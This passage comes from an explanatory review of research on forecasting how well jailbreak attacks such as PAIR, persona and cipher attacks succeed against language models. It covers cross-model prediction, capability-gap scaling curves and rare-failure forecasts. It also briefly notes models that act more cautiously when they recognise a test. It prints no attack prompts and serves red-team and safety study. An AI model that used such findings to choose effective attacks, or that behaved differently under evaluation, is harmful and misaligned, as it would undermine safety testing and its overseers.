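This result suggests that the baseline may be too simple, because it gives each model only one number for weakness. However, the two benchmarks that define the third factor are the only two that score answers by matching text, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The study also groups results by benchmark instead of by kind of attack, so it can't show how many numbers a forecaster would need for persona and cipher attacks.

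In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) needed at most a fifth of the test items on most of their benchmarks to rank held-out models by safety in nearly the same order as the full test. The ranking doesn't show which attacks a red team should try.

### Predicting jailbreak success on held-out models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, came closer to predicting an unseen model's weaknesses. They sent 2,622 prompts to each of 79 models and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They treated models as close if their answers to the same prompts were similar, and used the jailbreak success rates of nearby models to predict a new model's overall rate. The method doesn't use activations, so it also works on closed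 models.

In each of 200 random splits, the study used 50 models to make predictions about the other 29. It compared its method with the average of all the known models, the average for the same developer, and a Rasch model.

The Rasch model's mean error was 12.5 percentage points after five attack prompts were tried on the new model. Combining the Rasch model with similarity and the five attack results reduced the error to 10.8 points. These figures come from a keyword check, but a language-model judge ranked the models in much the same order.

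The benefit of similarity disappeared quickly as the researchers tried more attacks. The table shows how much it improved on simply counting successes on the new model:

| Attack prompts tried on the new model | Reduction in mean error from adding similarity |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 5 points |
| 10 | About 2 points |
| 50 | 0.2 to 0.3 points |

Sampling error explains most of this. If attacks succeed 40% of the time on a model, an estimate of that rate from five attacks will be off by about 17 percentage points on average, and an estimate from 50 attacks by less than six. Information about other models is therefore useful only when few attacks have been tested on the model itself.

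Helm and colleagues also compared models by their answers to harmless prompts. These answers predicted attack success about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts, so it might be possible to profile a model without attacking it. But the harmless prompts came from a jailbreak benchmark, and some may have looked suspicious. In another part of the study, models answered only 73% of a sample of 100 such prompts. The answers may have been informative because they showed how readily each model refuses. Answers to ordinary questions about cooking or history wouldn't show this.

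The random splits also made the test easier than predicting a model from a new family. The 79 models include three versions of GPT-4o, and when the researchers held out one, at least one of the others remained among the known models about 87% of the time. The researchers also grouped the prompts by subject, such as hate speech or cybercrime, rather than by type of attack. The study therefore shows that a forecaster can estimate a model's overall weakness, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can predict whether personas or ciphers will work better on that model.

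### Scaling laws for red-teaming

A model's capability can also help predict how well it resists attack. An expanded version of the study by Panfilov and colleagues covers more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with 29 targets. The attackers had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using PAIR and three other methods that write readable prompts. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

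They then fitted a curve to the gap in capability between attacker and target. For a score s between 0 and 1, let L(s) = log(s / (1 − s)). Their median curve is:

L(success rate) = 1.73 × (L(attacker's score) − L(target's score)) − 0.79

The predicted success rate is 31% when the attacker and target have equal scores. It falls to 8% when the attacker scores 0.6 and the target 0.8, and rises to 71% when those scores are reversed.

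The researchers tested the idea on models they hadn't used to fit the curves. The curve fitted to Qwen 2.5 models closely matched the results for proprietary reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. This is encouraging, but the Qwen curve was the best match among curves fitted to several model families. The Llama 3 curve predicts lower success for the same gap in capability, and a forecaster would have had to choose between the curves before seeing the results.

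Four early Llama models were far more resistant than expected from their capability. Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B had almost the same MMLU-Pro scores, about 0.26 and 0.27, but Vicuna was much easier to jailbreak. With the four Llama models excluded, a curve based on capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each of the remaining 25 targets. Excluding them makes the fit look better than a forecaster could expect, because nobody can know in advance whether a new model will be an outlier.

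The predicted rates also depend on the requests and methods. PAIR succeeded much more often on a second set of harmful requests, although stronger attackers still did better. More effective methods also shifted the curve. None of the four methods relies on ciphers, for which a more capable target could have the opposite effect because it may be better able to decode the request.

### Forecasting rare successes

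A red team whose first 1,000 prompts all fail may still want to know whether one of the next 100,000 will work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They calculate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, even if it didn't produce one when tested, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to follow a power law. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log(p) by about the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.01% among 100 prompts and 0.1% among 1,000. The value of −log(p) has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and we can continue the pattern:

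| Number of prompts | −log(p) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for the transformed probabilities, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line.

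Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Extending such curves far beyond the data is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success over repeated attempts doesn't follow a fixed power law, contrary to much earlier work. Its experiments used medium-sized open-weight models and up to about 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues forecast a different quantity, but the finding is still a reason to check the shape of a curve before relying on it at a much larger scale.

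The method also needs many results from the model itself. It predicts how untried prompts will perform on a model that researchers have already tested, so it can't replace evidence from other models when a new model appears.

### What a developer can see and an outsider can't

An outsider can't measure representational similarity on a closed model but can compare answers instead. Those answers come from the whole system, which may include filters and hidden instructions as well as the model. Helm and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of its replies were short content-filter blocks, so their result is weak evidence about how the model would behave without the filter.

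Even with full access, measuring how similar two models are on harmless prompts can miss the effects of safety training. Instructions can also change how vulnerable a model is without changing its weights. When Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different sets of standing instructions, its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A forecast based only on the weights would have been the same for all 100.

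Outsiders may not know when a forecast has become outdated either, because a company can replace the model behind a service without telling users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose detecting such changes by repeating a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers with earlier ones. They also look for models that behave more cautiously when they recognise a test, which would make any forecast too optimistic. When the researchers instructed models to be selectively cautious in this way, their method caught at least 80% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

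A developer knows which personas and encodings the safety training covered, and can test the model before and after each stage of that training. It can also run the model with and without its classifiers to see whether the model or a classifier stops each attack.

The developer is also much better placed to forecast rare failures. It can read the model's output probabilities directly, sample millions of answers without being blocked, and use past conversations to estimate what users will ask. An outsider usually has to estimate the same probabilities from a limited number of answers. But even the developer's forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who didn't adapt to the model, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.
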